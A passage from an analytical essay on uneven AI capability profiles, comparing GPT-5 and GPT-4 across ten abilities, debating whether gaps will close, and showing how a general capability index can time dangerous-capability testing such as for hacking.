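| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Mathematics and reasoning together accounted for 13 of those points, and none came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. Growth this uneven would keep AI from overtaking people at everything at once. Factor analysis can't detect shared gaps such as the one in memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. Both models scored zero on it, so there are no differences in their scores to correlate.

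The total of 57 has some of the faults of any average. It weights the ten abilities equally and lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, because it scored zero on at least one ability. Multiplication would be a better measure for a job that needs all ten abilities, while addition would suit a set of separate tasks that each need one.

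A profile based on human abilities may also leave out skills that psychologists rarely test because almost everyone has them, such as noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Since the standard is a well-educated adult, a system can be superhuman in mathematics and still be far from AGI, and one that scored 100 might not be superhuman at anything. The GPT-5 profile is also more than a year old. Models have gained 24 points on the ECI since then, so newer ones probably score higher in some of the areas where GPT-5 scored low.

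### Will the gaps close?

The case for convergence is that weaknesses have disappeared one after another as general capability has risen, and it is still rising. If all abilities depend largely on one underlying ability, as in the deep world that Burnham describes, a remaining gap is just a task with a high crossover. Slay the Spire is fairly good evidence for this position, because few customers would pay for a model that plays it well. ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence, because it is a prominent benchmark and developers have good reason to train models on similar puzzles. Closing a gap through targeted training doesn't show that other gaps will close without it.

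People who expect unevenness to last can point to how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can easily check the answer, as with a proof or a program that has to pass tests. Judging whether a chart is elegant or a research question is worth asking takes a skilled person, and skilled people disagree. Companies also put more effort into the fields that pay best. Kan and colleagues write that AI's effects are very uneven across the economy and expect them to become more uneven. The contrast that Hong and colleagues found between defined and open-ended tasks fits this explanation well.

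Both positions can be partly right, because AI's abilities can be uneven even if it is better than people at everything. A model could be far better than experts at mathematics but only slightly better at graphic design, leaving people with no advantage in either field. Lasting differences in how easily companies can train each ability might therefore delay AI from overtaking people at some tasks by years, but not prevent it.

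Because testers keep finding mistakes, people may also wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Once models stopped making a certain kind of mistake, testers looked for harder or stranger ones, and they will find some as long as any exist. To measure whether the profile is becoming more even, researchers would have to choose a wide range of tasks in advance, record how well people do them, and test every new model on the whole set. In a commentary on Mollick's post, Downes (2026) quotes him as wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last, but nobody has the data to answer that yet.

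Krakauer's view that AI is gaining dimensions rests on only four models from the latest period. Even if he is right, people may not keep an advantage, because AI could improve along all the dimensions at once, as the four models with scores of 92 and 96 illustrate. If one dimension instead continues to explain almost everything, AI could still overtake people at different abilities years apart.

Late-2026 models clearly fail the timing condition for uniform superiority, because they exceed people at competition mathematics but still fall short at ordinary research work. They also fail the benchmark condition, because two models with the same index differed by 17 points on real tasks. It is much less certain that any ability will stay below the human level permanently, and the speed at which gaps closed in 2026 suggests that we shouldn't count on it.

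### When a general index can warn of danger

The distinction between a model's general capability and how it compares with people matters for safety because companies and governments want to know when a model can do serious harm, for example by breaking into computer systems. A general index is easy to obtain and usually available soon after a model's release. Evaluators can use it to decide when to start worrying about a capability, as long as that capability tends to rise with the index.

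Suppose a model becomes dangerous at hacking when its hacking ability reaches 170 on the ECI's scale, and models' hacking ability typically differs from their overall index by 4 points. A gap of this size is realistic, since GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index was 4 points above its overall index.

| Overall index | Chance that hacking ability is already 170 or more |
|---|---|
| 158 | 0.1% |
| 162 | 2% |
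| 166 | 16% |
| 170 | 50% |

An evaluator who waited for the overall index to reach 170 would test half of the dangerous models too late. To keep the chance of testing any one model too late below 1%, the evaluator would have to start at about 161, roughly six months earlier at the recent pace. A stronger general factor makes the typical gap smaller, so the evaluator can safely start later.

An index can also help estimate when a dangerous capability will spread. *The Epoch Brief* reports that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of skill today, defenders may have about six to seven months before anyone can download a similar one. This estimate uses a separate index for cybersecurity, which is safer than assuming that the overall lag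 applies to cybersecurity too.

A low index can't show that a model is harmless, because a specialised model may still be excellent at one dangerous task. That task needs a direct test whenever a developer has trained the model specifically in a related field, or when a single missed case could be catastrophic. Models also need new tests after release if someone trains them further or gives them better tools, because the original index wouldn't reflect either change.

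Direct tests also have ceilings. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws, and OpenAI says the model reached the limit of what the test can measure. Evaluators would need harder tests, or trials on realistic systems, to find out how much more the model could do.

What evaluators should measure also depends on who would be hurt if the model failed. Kelly and colleagues' consistent scores matter most when people rely on a model, for example to monitor other AI systems, because one missed warning could be enough to cause harm. For misuse, the best of many attempts matters more, so a model too unreliable to trust with a company's security can still threaten it. For example, an attack that works only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries.

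A model's weakness offers little protection if a person can make up for it. Mollick thought a few hours of human work a week would be enough for a serious attempt at the business Fable 5.2 designed. A criminal could similarly supply the judgment the model lacks and leave the technical work to the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities should therefore include people working with the model, as well as the model working alone.
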